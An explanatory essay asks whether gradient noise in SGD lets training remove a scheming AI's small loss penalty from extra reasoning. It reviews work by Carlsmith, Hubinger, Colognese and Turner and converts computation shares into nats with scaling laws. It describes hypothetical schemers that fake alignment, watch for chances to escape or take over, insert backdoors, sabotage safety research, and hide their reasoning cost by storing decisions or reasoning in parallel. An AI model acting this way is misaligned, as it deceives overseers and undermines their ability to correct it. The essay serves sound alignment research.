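# Gradient noise and the smallest loss differences that stochastic gradient descent can resolve

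## What it means for training to tell two solutions apart

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants are the standard way to train neural networks. SGD adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, in many small steps. Each step aims to lower the network's average error, called the loss, but is noisy because it relies on an estimate from a small random sample of the training data. The noise hardly matters when one way of doing a task is much better than another, but it may matter a great deal when their losses differ by a few parts in a hundred thousand. Sampling error could then hide the difference, and the slightly worse solution could survive training. How small a difference SGD can act on is a question in optimization theory, and it bears on an argument in AI safety about whether training removes deceptive systems.

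### Loss, gradients and updates

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) defines the model's loss on a token as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit of loss is the nat. A token given a probability of one in nine has a loss of ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, and a token predicted with certainty has a loss of zero. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) averages this loss over the tokens in a context, and "loss" below means such a per-token average.

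*Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) compares a loss of 2 nats to choosing evenly among about seven tokens at every step. A difference of 3×10⁻⁵ nats is very small by comparison, such as the difference between a model that gives the right token a probability of 50% and one that gives it 49.9985%.

The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry states how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Computing it exactly would take a pass through all the data at every step. SGD instead draws a minibatch, a random sample of B examples, averages their gradients into an estimate g, and moves the weights θ a little way downhill:

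θ_new = θ − η·g

Here η is the learning rate, which scales the step. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, note that g equals the gradient over all the data on average, and that its variance is proportional to 1/B if the examples are drawn independently. The difference between these two gradients is the gradient noise.

If a weight is at 2.00, the true gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, an exact update would move the weight to 1.95. But a minibatch of four examples might give gradients of 1.3, −0.9, 0.2 and −1.0, which average −0.1 and move the weight the wrong way, to 2.01. If the next four examples give 0.4, 1.9, −0.3 and 1.2, the average is 0.8 and the weight drops to 1.93. The two noisy updates have lowered the weight by 0.07, while two exact updates would have lowered it by 0.10, assuming the true gradient stays at 0.5 over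 so short a distance.

Real runs repeat this step hundreds of thousands of times. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says the larger model was trained on 33 trillion tokens in minibatches of up to 94.4 million tokens, which implies at least about 350,000 updates. The learning rate stayed at 2.0×10⁻⁴ for most of the run and fell to a tenth of that near the end. DeepSeek's optimizers, Muon and AdamW, rescale the gradient before applying it, so these learning rates are not comparable with those in the examples here, which use plain SGD.

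The starting weights are random, as is the order of the data. The software generates both from a number called the random seed, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds end with slightly different models. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the starting weights and the data order separately and found that either one alone produced nearly as much spread in final loss as both together.

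### The schemer's handicap

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) asks whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that performs well in training as a means to gaining power later. A schemer has to work out that good performance serves its longer-term goal and keep checking whether the moment to act has come. A system that simply does the task can spend that computation on the task instead. This extra reasoning is the schemer's "speed cost", about 0.1% of the available computation in Carlsmith's rough example, and it might leave the schemer with a slightly higher loss. We call this loss penalty δ and use δ = 3×10⁻⁵ nats per token as a working value below, though nobody has measured it in a schemer. Whether so small a penalty matters depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, which is how far a model can fall short of the best possible training performance without being corrected.

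### Three questions in one

Training resolves a loss difference when it favours the lower-loss solution reliably rather than by chance. The question "Can SGD resolve a loss difference δ?" can mean at least three things.

One question is whether a single run will remove a computation that raises the loss by δ once the model has it. That requires a continuous path through the space of weights along which the computation fades and the loss keeps falling. The slope of the path matters as well as the total drop. If the weights must travel a distance d, the average slope is δ/d, and plain SGD at a constant learning rate η needs about d²/(ηδ) updates. A path ten times as long takes a hundred times as many updates for the same δ. Training can still follow the path when the noise is much larger than the slope at every update, because, as McCandlish and colleagues point out, the variance of small successive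 updates averages out.

Training can also tell two solutions apart by ending in the better of two separate basins more often than in the worse. A basin is a region of weight settings from which descent leads to the same low-loss area, and a barrier is the rise in loss between two basins. Descent from inside the worse basin does not lead toward the better one, however many tokens the run processes.

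Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found basins of this sort in practice. They compared copies of BERT, a small pretrained language model, that had been fine-tuned on text-classification tasks and differed only in the seed. Copies with similar scores on ordinary test data fell into clusters. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, models in one cluster relied on which words the sentences shared, while those in the other were sensitive to syntax. The loss rose along straight lines between models in different clusters but stayed low between models in the same cluster. Further training did not generally correct the weaker strategy. On a paraphrase task, models near the edge of their cluster sometimes moved toward the better one, but models near the middle became more firmly settled where they were. This is good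 evidence that runs get trapped, but weaker evidence about very small differences in loss, because ordinary test performance also differed somewhat between the clusters.

Curved paths of nearly constant loss often join separate solutions, but SGD does not necessarily follow them. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, placed image classifiers partway along such paths and confined SGD to the path. The models moved back to the ends, in one case even though the loss rose on the way. The loss surface curves more sharply in the middle of the path, and gradient noise tends to push weights away from sharply curved regions. This noise can therefore keep SGD from following a path even when the loss falls along it.

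The remaining sense of "resolve" concerns an observer who trains many models of each kind and compares their average final losses. Seed variance, the spread between runs that differ only in seed, makes this difficult. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) trained a 50-million-parameter model on 6 billion tokens with five seeds and estimated a seed-induced standard deviation of 2.67×10⁻³ nats, about ninety times the reference penalty. If both kinds of model vary that much, the observer needs about 63,000 runs of each kind for the difference in averages to be two standard errors from zero (a calculation from those two figures). Nobody will do this for a large model, and *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of uncertainty in evaluating language models, describes even estimating seed noise as too expensive at large scale.

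A penalty ninety times smaller than the seed variance may still be large enough for training to act on, because SGD follows the slopes at its current weights and does not compare finished runs. Whatever made another run's loss higher or lower has no effect on those slopes. Carlsmith suggests that the schemer's handicap could easily be "in the noise relative to other factors", such as the size of the model's scratchpad and how early training stops. Scratchpad size differs between training set-ups, so it could make δ hard for an observer to detect while δ still affects the gradient within a run. Stopping early, however, does limit selection within the run, because it leaves the weights less time to move.

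### A toy with two solutions

The answers differ even for a model with one adjustable weight, w. At w = 0, the lean solution, the model only does its task. At w = 1 it also carries out the extra computation, and its loss is higher by δ = 3×10⁻⁵. The loss rises steeply outside this range, which keeps w between 0 and 1. Every run starts at w = 1 and lasts 350,000 updates of plain SGD at a constant learning rate. The other settings are invented for illustration, and the outcomes are calculated on the assumption that the noise is independent from one update to the next.

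| Loss between the two solutions | Learning rate | Gradient noise per update (standard deviation) | Where w ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even slope | 0.2 | 0.003 | Within a few hundredths of the lean end |
| Even slope | 0.2 | 0.03 | Almost anywhere; in the lean half in about 54% of runs |
| Even slope | 0.02 | 0.003 | About a fifth of the way to the lean end |
| Hump 0.01 nats high, midway | 0.2 | 0.003 | At the costly end |

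In the top row, the slope is a hundredth of the noise at each update, yet training still removes the computation that raises the loss before the run ends. Averaging over all 350,000 updates divides the noise by the square root of 350,000, which reduces it to about 5×10⁻⁶, and the slope is six times that.

With ten times more noise, the gradients contain so little information that even pooling every gradient from the run would give the wrong direction for the slope about 28% of the time. With the smaller learning rate, the gradients contain ample information and the weight moves steadily in the right direction, but too slowly to arrive before the run ends. The hump is a barrier over 300 times as high as δ, and neither more data nor a longer run of the same kind would realistically get the weight across it.

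If the hump stays in place and the starting weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half the runs end in each solution. If the hump moves to w = 0.3, 70% of the runs end in the solution with the higher loss. The share of runs that end in each solution depends on the width of its basin, and δ has almost no effect.

If the toy had other weights that made final losses vary between seeds as much as they did in the 50-million-parameter model, training on the even slope of the top row would still remove the computation that raises the loss in run after run. An observer who held w at 1 in half the runs would need the 63,000 runs per group to detect the increase in loss. With the hump in place, training leaves the computation in the model, but the observer can set w to 0 in one finished model and compare the two versions on the same text. If the difference in loss varies from token to token with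 a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, and we treat tokens as independent, about 450,000 tokens are enough to detect δ at two standard errors.

### The order of checks

For anyone judging a claim that training would, or would not, select against some small penalty, a sensible order is:

1. State the penalty in nats per token: over which text, against which alternative, with what held equal. Settle whether the claim concerns removal within a run, the choice between basins, or a comparison of finished models. Seed variance bears directly only on the comparison of finished models.
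2. Measure the gradient noise and set it against the slope that the penalty produces. The usual summary is the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which noise and true gradient are about equal in size, but it describes the whole network and may be a poor guide to one faint direction.
3. Add up the signal over all the training tokens. If the data together could not reveal δ, the inquiry can stop, since no optimizer can extract what the data do not contain. Some other pressure, such as a penalty on large weights, may still remove the computation, but δ is then not the reason.
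4. Work out how far the weights can move before the learning rate runs out, using the actual optimizer and schedule. AdamW may move a weight much further than plain SGD would on the same faint gradient.
5. Look for a barrier, including the kind that noise and curvature create on a path of flat loss. This check comes late because it is the hardest to carry out, and it can overturn a favourable answer from all the earlier ones. How high a barrier has to be depends on the effective temperature, a measure in units of loss of how strongly gradient noise shakes the weights.
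6. Repeat the exercise for any reinforcement learning, where the penalty is a shortfall in reward and nats per token no longer apply. McCandlish and colleagues expect the noise scale to be larger in complex tasks of this kind, because the environment is itself random and it is hard to trace a reward back to the actions that earned it.

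## How much extra computation a schemer is said to need

Expressing a schemer's speed disadvantage in nats requires an estimate of how much extra computation it does. The 0.1% figure comes from a short calculation by Carlsmith, who calls it "very initial and hazy" and invites readers to attempt a more rigorous one. The calculation covers only part of the reasoning he thinks a schemer must do.

### What a schemer has to think about

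A schemer decides to play along with training and checks for a chance to escape human control or take over. It may also choose to undermine its overseers in the meantime, for example by inserting backdoors into the code it writes or deliberately doing poor work on safety research. Carlsmith calls this "early undermining", and scheming doesn't require it.

He thinks the decision to play along plausibly takes little computation. The model only has to infer that its goals are better served if it avoids modification and gains power later, and that performing well in training is the way to do both.

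Checking for opportunities looks harder, at least for models only somewhat more capable than humans. Carlsmith compares the model to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state, where the police control much of the information and constantly try to trick people into crimes. A schemer could store the decision to play along, but it may have to check for opportunities again and again. Checking too much hurts its work on the task, while being too cautious about acting gives humans time to get AI systems under control.

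Early undermining takes even more computation, because the model has to do the damage, hide it and keep its cover story consistent through audits. Training also directly penalizes any undermining that lowers reward.

According to Carlsmith, the people most worried about schemers tend to expect all this extra computation to be small. He suspects that they imagine a model far more capable than its overseers, like an adult playing a bluffing game with children. If that is right, the extra computation a schemer needs falls as models outgrow their oversight and rises as the oversight improves.

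Schemers might also have a handicap that involves no extra reasoning steps. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people stacking bricks for a million years, one who loves doing it and one who wants the money at the end. He would bet on the first, who has developed tastes and habits suited to the work. A similar difference between models would add to δ, but Carlsmith considers the argument speculative and gives it little weight.

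### Ten steps out of ten thousand

The 0.1% covers only the decision to play along. Carlsmith supposes a purely feedforward network, in which information passes through the layers once, from input to output. It has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, meaning operations that have to happen one after another because each needs the result of the last. He then supposes that the decision takes at least ten of these steps and that the model does not start working toward reward until it has finished them:

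10 / 10,000 = 0.001 = 0.1%

Carlsmith assumes these numbers and offers no measurements for them. He supposes at least ten steps out of fewer than 10,000, which is at least 0.1% of the serial steps. The share would be larger in a shallower network.

The inference from serial steps to computation is doubtful. Each layer performs many operations in parallel, so ten serial steps use up 0.1% of the computation only if the rest of the network does nothing useful during those steps. Carlsmith acknowledges that the figure may not hold for a model that can reason about scheming in parallel with its work on the task. A model can probably do this at least partly, because it has to parse its input and recall relevant facts whatever its goals are, and it can do so while still deciding whether to cooperate.

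The calculation also assumes that the model could have used the ten steps to lower its loss. A standard feedforward network does about the same amount of computation on easy and hard tokens. If the next word is obvious, spending ten steps on something else may not raise the loss at all. The loss rises only on tokens where the model is short of computation.

Carlsmith's remaining caveats concern recurrence and memory. A recurrent model reuses its own results as input, so the number of layers no longer determines the number of steps. A model with memory can decide once to play along with training and reuse that decision. The table shows how much such changes affect the estimate. Its figures are calculated from Carlsmith's ten steps, at up to ten steps per layer. The other settings are invented for illustration.

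| How the model carries out the ten steps | Share of computation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 layers, and the whole network waits | 0.1% |
| 100 layers, and the whole network waits | 1% |
| 1,000 layers, using a hundredth of the network's width while the rest works on the task | 0.001% |
| 1,000 layers, and the whole network waits, but only once every 1,000 tokens | 0.0001% |

The last row ignores the cost of looking up the stored decision, which is presumably small but not zero.

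Carlsmith points out that storing the decision also takes up room, and that storing it in the weights uses parameters, much as a more complicated goal would. A stored rule such as "do well in training" might also make the scheming unnecessary. Once the rule produces good behaviour, SGD could fix it in place and remove the goals that led to it, and the model would no longer be a schemer.

### What a simpler goal saves

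Carlsmith made the calculation to compare the extra computation a schemer would need with an advantage it might have, which is a simpler goal. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to cooperate with training, so SGD could give a schemer a very simple one. A model that actually cares about what its developers want may need a more complicated goal.

Carlsmith thinks this advantage is tiny. Both kinds of model need concepts such as honesty and human approval to understand the world, so the schemer saves only the extra parameters needed to use a more complicated concept as its goal. He estimates that this saves at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

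A footnote to *New report* (2023), the post in which Carlsmith announced *Scheming AIs*, suggests an even smaller number. If a model has about 10¹⁵ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them, because 2⁵⁰ is slightly more than 10¹⁵. At one parameter per bit, pointing to the more complicated goal takes at most about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model's parameters.

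On the first estimate, the percentage of extra computation is therefore a thousand times the percentage of parameters saved, and on the second it is 20 million times as large. Carlsmith has no way to convert computation into parameters, and argues only that it would be strange for the much smaller percentage to matter more.

Parallel processing could change the comparison. If the ten steps occupied only a thousandth of the network's width, the extra computation would be 0.0001%, which equals the first estimate of the saving and is 20,000 times the second. If the second estimate is closer to the truth, Carlsmith's conclusion that the extra computation is the larger effect therefore holds even if his numbers are off by a lot.

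The absolute size of the speed cost is much less certain. Carlsmith says he is asking only which effect is larger. But whether SGD can resolve the difference depends on the absolute size, and the table's modest changes in assumptions shift that size by a factor of 10,000.

### Slack

Carlsmith, in *On "slack" in training*, compares training with little slack to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits. Training with a lot of slack is like a firm whose employees drink martinis at lunch and only have to bring in some money now and then. If a certain sort of employee would make less profit, that is a good reason to expect not to find one at the first firm, but a poor reason at the second.

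Slack is different from a lack of variety in the training data. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold things it sees. A model that wants gold objects of any kind will do as well as one that wants coins, so training with no slack could produce either. Slack also allows training to produce models that collect fewer coins, perhaps because they waste time thinking before they set off. A schemer's extra reasoning causes the same kind of shortfall, so more varied data would not expose it unless the extra reasoning reduced performance more on the new tasks.

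Carlsmith guesses that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, has less slack than later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. He thinks developers could probably reduce slack by training for longer and on more data. He has no measurements of slack, and he admits that he cannot define it much more precisely than he has and that the idea may be misleading. For comparing two solutions, slack can at least be expressed in nats, as the largest δ that training leaves uncorrected.

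Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of a schemer's extra computation probably outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal, but that both could be lost in the noise, especially if there is a lot of slack. In that case, he says, what to believe about schemers depends on what one believed beforehand. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is trained with ordinary methods. This estimate is a subjective judgement that weighs many other arguments, and is not calculated from the step count.

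In a later post, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, Roger writes that reasoning models have enough slack to think about takeover plans, but he reports no traces of scheming in their scratchpads in regular training environments.

### Rewarding speed on purpose

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who calls scheming "deceptive alignment", agrees that schemers are at a disadvantage on speed. Hubinger (2022) asks in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* which of several models SGD would produce if all performed perfectly in training. The answer depends on SGD's inductive biases, its tendencies to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

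Hubinger looks at two such biases. A bias toward simplicity favours algorithms that take little information to specify in the weights, and he thinks it helps schemers. A bias toward speed favours algorithms that do less computation when they run, which counts against schemers because they must take "at least a couple of extra steps" to determine what to do. He does not estimate what share of the computation those steps take.

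All the models in Hubinger's comparison perform equally well, so the loss difference δ is zero by assumption. A schemer's extra steps then count against it only if SGD favors faster algorithms even when they perform no better. Carlsmith allows for this, but also for the possibility that the extra reasoning lowers performance and SGD responds to the difference. The size of δ matters only in the second case.

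Hubinger doubts that developers could use a speed bias to keep schemers out, because he thinks it would make their models "extremely uncompetitive". Developers build bigger models because more computation gives better results. He also points to double descent, where test performance gets better as models grow, then worse, then better again. On his graph, from language models trained on a translation task, performance on new data is worst at about the size where a model first becomes able to fit the training data, so choosing the smallest model that fits the data would mean choosing the one that generalizes worst.

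This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because parameter count is a crude measure of speed. A wide, shallow network can have more parameters than a narrow, deep one and still need fewer serial steps. Carlsmith also reports an objection from Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, that current models do not fit their training data at all, so it is unclear what the peak on the graph means for them.

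Hubinger's objection applies to pressure that developers add. When a network has a fixed size and needs all its computation for a task, using some of it for scheming makes its predictions worse, even without a special penalty. Developers would face the drawback Hubinger describes only if they tried to strengthen this effect.

In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, a post written under Hubinger's mentorship, Colognese (2022) considers what form the added pressure should take. He distinguishes two kinds of "speed prior", his term for a preference for fast programs among those that perform equally well. A max speed prior is based on the most computation a program has available on any input, while an average-case speed prior is based on how much the program uses on average.

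Suppose half of all tasks need 10,000 steps and the other half need 2,000, and a schemer spends ten extra steps on scheming during each easy task. Its maximum is 10,000, the same as an honest program's, so a max speed prior does not penalize the extra steps. Its average rises from 6,000 to 6,005, which an average-case prior does penalize.

Colognese describes several ways to build in such a preference. In "pondering", a network runs repeatedly on its own output, and developers penalize the number of runs. In "early exiting", they attach outputs to the hidden layers and penalize the network for answering late. In Carlsmith's imaginary network, ten steps are a thousandth of one run, so adding them would usually leave the number of runs, and therefore the pondering penalty, unchanged. Ten steps amount to about one layer, which early exiting could just detect if every layer had its own output.

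Colognese acknowledges weaknesses in both methods. A program that is already deceptive could delay essential work until the late layers to gain time to scheme. Memory weakens any speed prior, because a program can store and reuse the results of its scheming. If the preference for speed is too strong, training may produce something like a lookup table, which is fast but useless on new inputs. Tests for deception, by contrast, strengthen the effect of a speed prior, because a schemer has to use computation to pass them. Colognese argues for these claims but does not test them in trained models.

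### Does SGD find the solution with the lower loss?

Even if a schemer has a slightly higher loss, SGD won't necessarily get rid of it. Alex Turner, a researcher who posts as TurnTrout, raised this problem in the comments on *New report*. He complained that people describe an algorithm in words, think of another that would get a lower loss, and conclude that SGD favors the second. He thinks loss constrains training much less tightly than that.

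Turner's best evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The small model reaches a substantially lower loss than a model of the same size that starts from random weights and trains on the data in the usual way until it stops improving. Evidently, weights with a lower loss existed and ordinary training failed to find them. Turner also notes that developers often stop training early to save computation. The best theoretical guarantee he knew of put an image classifier's error at no more than 2.7% when the actual error was 2%, which is far too imprecise to prove anything about differences of a few parts in a hundred thousand.

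He was replying to Hubinger, who had suggested in the same thread that scheming might be the easiest way for a model to work out how to do well in training. But the objection applies equally to the argument that a speed cost will protect us from schemers, because that argument also infers that SGD will choose a model from the fact that it has lower loss. Carlsmith replied that his discussion of slack was about exactly this question. He added that arguments from loss can also count against schemers, because of the speed cost.

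Hubinger defended this style of argument by saying that SGD selects models on some combination of loss and inductive bias, and that although nobody knows the combination, one can hold either factor fixed and study the other. Turner denied that anyone knows even this much in the sense the argument requires. He asked what "training selects for low loss algorithms" was supposed to mean, and described training as a series of updates that each reduce the loss locally along the steepest direction.

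Turner seems right that the inference is invalid in general. But his evidence mostly concerns whether SGD can find good weights from a distant starting point. Distillation is much weaker evidence about a computation already in the model that small changes could shrink while lowering the loss. Turner's description of training implies that SGD will tend to shrink such a computation if the slope is steep enough relative to the noise and training lasts long enough.

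Even so, SGD could reduce the extra computation without removing the scheming. Hubinger's talk describes scheming as stable because a schemer performs well whatever its ultimate goal, so changing the goal would not lower the loss. A loss penalty from the extra reasoning would disturb this stability, since reducing that reasoning would lower the loss. But the easiest improvement might be a schemer that reasons more efficiently, by storing its conclusions or running some steps in parallel with the task. Each such improvement would also reduce δ, leaving less pressure for the next. Whether SGD would remove the scheming or only make it more efficient depends on which changes to the weights lower the loss fastest, and nobody in the exchange had evidence about that.

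Another commenter argued that any computation a network performs needs circuits, which restrict what the weights can be. On this view, extra reasoning makes a model more complicated as well as slower, so a bias toward simplicity would not favour schemers. Carlsmith answered that "maybe the strongest single argument against scheming" combines the claim that SGD would favour non-schemers because schemers do extra reasoning with the claim that training has little enough slack and path-dependence for SGD to produce the kind of model it favours. He found both claims plausible but was less confident in them than the commenter.

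A threshold would help to settle the second claim, but none of these works derives one from measured gradient noise, or gives a loss difference, a share of computation or a number of training tokens at which selection against schemers would begin. Hubinger does express the overall problem as a number of "bits underwater", meaning how strongly SGD favours deceptive models by default. He thinks ten bits might be manageable, perhaps by training several models and combining them, while 10,000 might require developers to redesign training completely. He does not know which is closer to the truth, and he gives no way to convert bits into a difference in loss.

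## Turning extra reasoning into a loss penalty per token

Scaling laws offer a rough way to convert a share of a model's computation into a difference in loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on. If scheming uses a fraction f of a network's capacity, the loss might rise about as much as it would in an honest model that was smaller by the same fraction, though parts of this assumption are doubtful.

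### The formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the law that most later work starts from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the final loss in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that no model can remove.
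- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited data, and B and β play the same roles in it.

Now suppose that scheming leaves the model with only N(1 − f) useful parameters, while D stays the same. E and the data term cancel, and the penalty is

δ = (A/N^α)·[(1 − f)^(−α) − 1]

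When f is small, (1 − f)^(−α) is close to 1 + αf, so

δ ≈ α·(A/N^α)·f

At f = 0.1% the approximation is off by less than a thousandth of δ.

### The reference penalty

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Their published constants are A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. Seventy billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term A/N^α is 0.083 nats, which is all that an infinitely large model could gain over Chinchilla on the same data. With Carlsmith's 0.1% for f, the penalty is

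δ ≈ 0.34 × 0.083 × 0.001 ≈ 2.8×10⁻⁵ nats per token

which rounds to the reference penalty of 3×10⁻⁵.

The 2022 constants contain a known error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the law. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the 2022 paper had rounded β too coarsely. Their fit gives A = 482.01 and α = 0.3478. The new values hardly change δ, because the higher α offsets the higher A. The large corrections are to E, B and β, which do not appear in the formula for δ.

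The new fit has standard errors of 125 for A and 0.02 for α. A fit with a higher α also needs a higher A to match the same runs, so the error in δ should be much smaller than the separate errors suggest, even though raising α by 0.02 alone would cut δ by about a third.

A slowdown can also be treated as a reduction in compute rather than in parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the exponent at which the reducible loss L − E falls with compute, if developers divide their training compute optimally between parameters and data, as αβ/(α + β), or 0.178 with the corrected constants. Chinchilla trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens, which puts its reducible loss at 0.157 nats. Losing 0.1% of the compute therefore raises the loss by 0.178 × 0.157 × 0.001 = 2.8×10⁻⁵ nats, the same as losing 0.1% of the parameters. The results match because, at the optimal division,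 losing 1% of the parameters raises the loss as much as losing 1% of the data, so it makes no difference which of them the lost compute would have gone to.

These results, all calculated from the published constants, compare as follows:

| Constants | Parameters | Lost fraction f | δ (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 Chinchilla | 70 billion | 0.1% | 2.8×10⁻⁵ |
| Corrected refit | 70 billion | 0.1% | 2.8×10⁻⁵ |
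| Corrected refit, compute-based exponent | 70 billion | 0.1% of compute | 2.8×10⁻⁵ |
| 2022 Chinchilla | 70 billion | 0.0001% | 2.8×10⁻⁸ |
| 2022 Chinchilla | 1 trillion | 0.1% | 1.1×10⁻⁵ |

For the same f, a model with ten times as many parameters has a penalty about 2.2 times smaller. If the larger model is also deeper, and scheming takes a fixed number of steps, f shrinks too, so the penalty falls by more.

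### Other fits of the law

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute. But δ depends only on the size term, and newer fits are a better check on that term.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fitted the law to ordinary language models as a baseline for studying looped ones, and found A = 58 and α = 0.251. These constants are very different from Chinchilla's, yet they give almost the same δ at 70 billion parameters. The agreement is partly luck, since they warn that their runs constrain A only loosely, and their largest training budget was about 27,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's.

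Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that the law has the wrong shape. Adding the size and data terms implies that the value of an extra parameter does not depend on how much data the model sees. In their runs it does, and increasing both together lowers the loss more than the sum predicts. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

On their own grid of runs k is about 0.31, and the new law predicts the largest held-out runs with an average error of 0.7%, against 5.2% for the old one. The penalty becomes

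δ ≈ k·(A/N^α + B/D^β)^(k−1)·α·(A/N^α)·f

so it now depends on the data. For a 70-billion-parameter model it is 4.1×10⁻⁵ at 1.4 trillion tokens and 7.1×10⁻⁵ at ten times as many. Long training makes each parameter more valuable, and a schemer gives up more by diverting some of them. The case for coupling is weaker on the original Chinchilla runs, where k comes out much closer to 1 and the new law predicts about as well as the old.

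Inbar and Sernau (2024), in *Time Matters*, kept the 2022 exponents and fitted the other constants to 1,535 small models trained for three hours each. They got A = 195.76, less than half the original value, and suspect that such constants are highly sensitive to set-up details.

The highest estimate comes from the older law of Kaplan and colleagues. Under that law, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, which implies an exponent of 0.074. The law has no floor E, so the exponent applies to the whole loss of about 2 nats, most of which no model can remove. This estimate therefore probably overstates the penalty for a large model.

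| Fit | δ at 70 billion parameters and f = 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Inbar and Sernau | 1.4×10⁻⁵ |
| Schwethelm and colleagues, ordinary models | 2.8×10⁻⁵ |
| Videau and colleagues, terms added | 3.5×10⁻⁵ |
| Videau and colleagues, terms coupled | 4.1×10⁻⁵ |
| Kaplan and colleagues' 5% per doubling | 1.5×10⁻⁴ |

These values are calculated from each fit, using 1.4 trillion training tokens for the coupled law. The table leaves out a second set of runs in *Skaling* because their fitted loss floor of 0.45 is so low that the loss is probably not in nats per token.

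The fits differ by a factor of about ten, or three without the 2020 law. Even a single set of runs can support very different curves. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of runs for alternative constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. Chinchilla is only about four times the size of the largest models in the original fit, so the reference penalty is a fairly short extrapolation. The trillion-parameter row is a much longer one, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that a scaling law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

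Still, the choice of constants affects δ far less than the choice of f. Depending on the previous section's assumptions about parallel work and memory, f ranges from 1% to 0.0001%, so δ ranges from about 3×10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻⁸.

### Lost steps are not lost parameters

The formula treats extra reasoning as a reduction in model size. A schemer keeps all its weights but, according to Carlsmith's calculation, loses serial steps, so a scaling law that separates depth from width would be more suitable.

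In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs, splitting the size term into one part that depends on the network's width and another that depends on its number of layers. The depth part fell with an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, or roughly as one over the number of layers, so losing 0.1% of the layers should raise that part by about 0.1%.

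We can calculate the depth part if the network has the best proportions for its size. Liu and colleagues take both exponents to be close to 1, and the parameter count grows as width squared times depth. The depth part is then a third of the size term, or about 0.028 nats for Chinchilla, and δ is again 2.8×10⁻⁵. In a well-proportioned network, losing one layer in a thousand therefore raises the loss about as much as losing a thousandth of the parameters in any other way. The real Chinchilla models only roughly follow those proportions.

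Liu and colleagues also explain the exponent: most middle layers seem to make similar small corrections, and the network gains from depth mainly by averaging out their errors. If so, losing ten steps makes the average slightly less accurate on a typical token but doesn't break a chain of reasoning, which fits a small, smooth penalty. A few tokens may still need a long chain, and the loss on those would rise more.

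Schwethelm and colleagues separate steps from parameters differently, using looped models, which run the same block of layers several times. They kept the total computation at 20 layers' worth, reduced the number of distinct layers, and found that running a block r times is worth about r^0.46 distinct blocks. By their law, removing 0.1% of the repeats without removing any parameters lowers the effective parameter count by at most 0.046%. The loss penalty would be at most about 1.3×10⁻⁵.

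*Parcae* (2026), another study of looped models, counts every repeat as if it had its own parameters, which would make lost steps and lost parameters equivalent. Schwethelm and colleagues tried the same assumption on their runs, and the fit was clearly worse. But their exponent is not fixed, since two changes to the training recipe and the architecture moved it to 0.38 and 0.65.

The correct penalty therefore depends on whether scheming needs weights of its own. If it does, the original formula is reasonable, but if it only uses some of the computing time of weights that also serve the task, the penalty may be less than half as large. An experiment could test for this error by removing repeats and parameters separately and checking whether removing equal fractions of each raises the loss equally.

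### Spare capacity

The formula also assumes that all of the model's capacity was doing something useful. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, compared a 64-layer model of 6.38 billion parameters with a 32-layer model of 6.86 billion. The deeper model's loss was 0.12 nats higher. By the 2022 constants, its smaller size should account for only about 0.005 nats of that, so the extra layers apparently didn't help. A schemer in such a network might use some of those layers without raising the loss. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares two separately trained designs, and layers that make training harder may still do necessary work in the trained model.

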